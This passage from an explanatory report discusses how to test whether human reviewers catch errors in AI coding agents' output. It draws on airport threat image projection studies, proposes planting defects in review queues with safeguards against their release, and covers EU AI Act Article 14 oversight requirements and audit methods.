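| 1 | Set 1 without the panel | Set 2 with the panel |
| 2 | Set 2 without the panel | Set 1 with the panel |
| 3 | Set 1 with the panel | Set 2 without the panel |
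| 4 | Set 2 with the panel | Set 1 without the panel |

If set 1 is easier, it now helps both interfaces equally. Practice and tiredness also affect both equally, since each interface comes first for half of the people. But people who start with the panel may get into the habit of looking up definitions and keep doing it after the panel is gone, which would hide part of its benefit. The team can check for this by comparing only the first halves, though this leaves fewer judgements and loses the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

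Counterbalancing also can't make a few defects represent all the others. With six defects, a team learns how the panel affects those six, however many people take part. The team can generalize better from thirty defects, each reviewed by a few people, than from six that everybody reviews.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

People in a laboratory know they are in a study and may try harder than usual. Airports test screeners during normal work with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray system occasionally inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the threat disappears and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. If the screener doesn't react to an inserted image in time,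 the system displays a message about the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

Airports use the method to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert, because real bombs are rare. In the European Union, screeners whose detection rate is too low must take more training.

The best evidence on the measurements comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system inserted a fictional threat into 2.9% of bags. When the average detection rate was below 90%, a screener had to see roughly 100 fictional threats for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people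 rather than luck. That is enough for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

The scores also predicted performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding one. But screeners detected a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean the screener would find 90% of real threats. The study didn't test whether the fictional threats improve screeners' skill.

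Some fictional threats look fake. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images. They judged that 34% had a visible fault, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. Screeners might learn to look for such faults instead of weapons.

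In the 2025 experiment, Riz à Porta and colleagues found that threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to the other items. The effect seems small so far, since they estimate that the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of fictional threats instead of 11.7% if none had been at an odd angle.

Buser and colleagues also had no false alarm rate, because the system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained forbidden liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out, so rejecting them was correct. An airport can solve this by showing complete prepared images of bags, some of them without a threat. Screeners who encounter threats only as test images may also relax once the system indicates that a suspicious object isn't a test image, so the researchers want airports to continue covert tests.

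### Planting errors in a live review queue

A software team could test code review in a similar way. The review tool would copy a real pull request, plant a defect in the copy and add the copy to the review queue. After the reviewer gives a verdict, the tool would reveal the defect and ask the reviewer to check the original, just as screeners examine a bag again.

The planted defect must never reach customers, so approving the copy that contains it should only record the verdict. A separate program should keep the copy out of the main code in case a bug in the planting tool releases it. The team must also stop colleagues and other agents from building on the flawed version. For approval prompts, the tool could change only the text on the screen, so the agent has no dangerous command to run.

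Reviewers should consent to being tested with planted defects. The screeners in the airport study knew that the system was monitoring them. Reviewers should likewise know that the team plants defects, what it records and who sees the results, though not when to expect a defect. If a planted bug appears under a colleague's name, that colleague has to agree too. Managers should be especially careful with individual scores. A reviewer who finds six of ten planted defects could have a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. If pay or promotion depended on such a score, reviewers would also have a reason to hunt for planted defects and warn one another about them.

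Planted defects should be about as rare as real ones. If 10% of the agent's changes are flawed, planting defects in another 3% makes little difference. But if one approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, planting one in every 100 makes dangerous prompts 11 times as common. Reviewers would probably become more willing to refuse, and the results would overstate how well they do in normal use.

When planted defects are realistically rare, measuring an individual reviewer takes a long time. A programmer who reviews ten changes a day, 3% of which contain a planted defect, needs about 333 working days to see 100 planted defects. Screeners at the airport, by contrast, saw an average of 345 fictional threats in six months. Comparing two interfaces is more practical because the team can pool reviewers' results. Testing each interface with 173 planted defects requires roughly 11,500 changes in total,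 which fifty such programmers could review in about 23 working days, or somewhat longer after allowing for the design effect.

### From a trial to everyday use

A team can test a new interface in stages, starting in a laboratory. A few volunteers then use it at work, with planted defects in the queue. If that goes well, the team assigns it at random to half of the reviewers. The team should decide in advance which result would end the trial, such as a ten-point drop in the detection rate. Giving each reviewer one interface is usually better than assigning an interface to each change, because reviewers who switch several times a day will carry habits from one interface to the other.

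Meta's randomised trials of AI patches measured only time. Planted defects would also let the team measure whether reviewers catch errors. The team should also look beyond the review itself. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, argue that a review's effectiveness depends on the whole process, from writing the description to learning from past mistakes. If reviewers can see every definition in a panel, authors might stop explaining their changes, and a test on old pull requests would not reveal this.

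People's attention to security warnings declined within days, so a panel that seems helpful in its first week may go unnoticed after six months. The team should measure detection again later, while some reviewers continue with the old interface. Without this comparison, the team couldn't tell whether the panel had lost its effect or the agent's mistakes had become harder to find. It should also use new defects in each round. At the airport, detection of fictional threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often.

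Planted defects may also differ from the mistakes AI makes. People who write defects tend to choose ones that are easy to define and score. An agent might instead invent a plausible ticket price or misread a requirement consistently throughout a long change. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their short tasks and planted defects didn't capture real development with today's agents, and recommend studying failures that occur naturally in larger projects.

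A team could collect such failures from its own history by restoring agents' buggy changes to the version that reviewers approved. This would leave out defects that nobody has noticed yet. Alternatively, the team could have an agent attempt the same task many times and keep the versions that pass the visible tests but fail a more thorough hidden set. This would find only the kinds of defects that the hidden tests can detect. Including both human-written and AI-written defects would show whether the panel helps with each. The team should repeat the test when it switches to a new model, which may make different mistakes.

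### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and some medical uses, but would not normally include an online shop's coding agent. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

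Awareness is a weak requirement, because a notice that AI can make mistakes might satisfy it without helping anyone find them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions can't prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system decides how many scans each doctor has to check in an hour.

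These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

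No finished European standard yet sets out how companies can show that they comply with Article 14. A draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The next section starts on the same page, so the clause is less than a page long and can hardly contain a full procedure with sample sizes and scoring rules. Even when the standard is final, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains for a related standard. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, that also offers guidance on human oversight.

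*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to audit human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseers about automation bias. This takes few resources, but the auditor could approve oversight that doesn't work. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and the auditor counts how many errors they catch. This requires expertise in running experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. The paper suggests combining the two, with an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear. It also warns that without concrete, testable standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

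In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisor advises companies to include a "forced error mode", which plants errors to test whether users trust the system too much (AESIA, 2025). One of the guide's two running examples is a smart insulin pump. A forced error mode in such a pump would need the same protection as a planted bug, because a deliberately wrong dose must never reach the patient.
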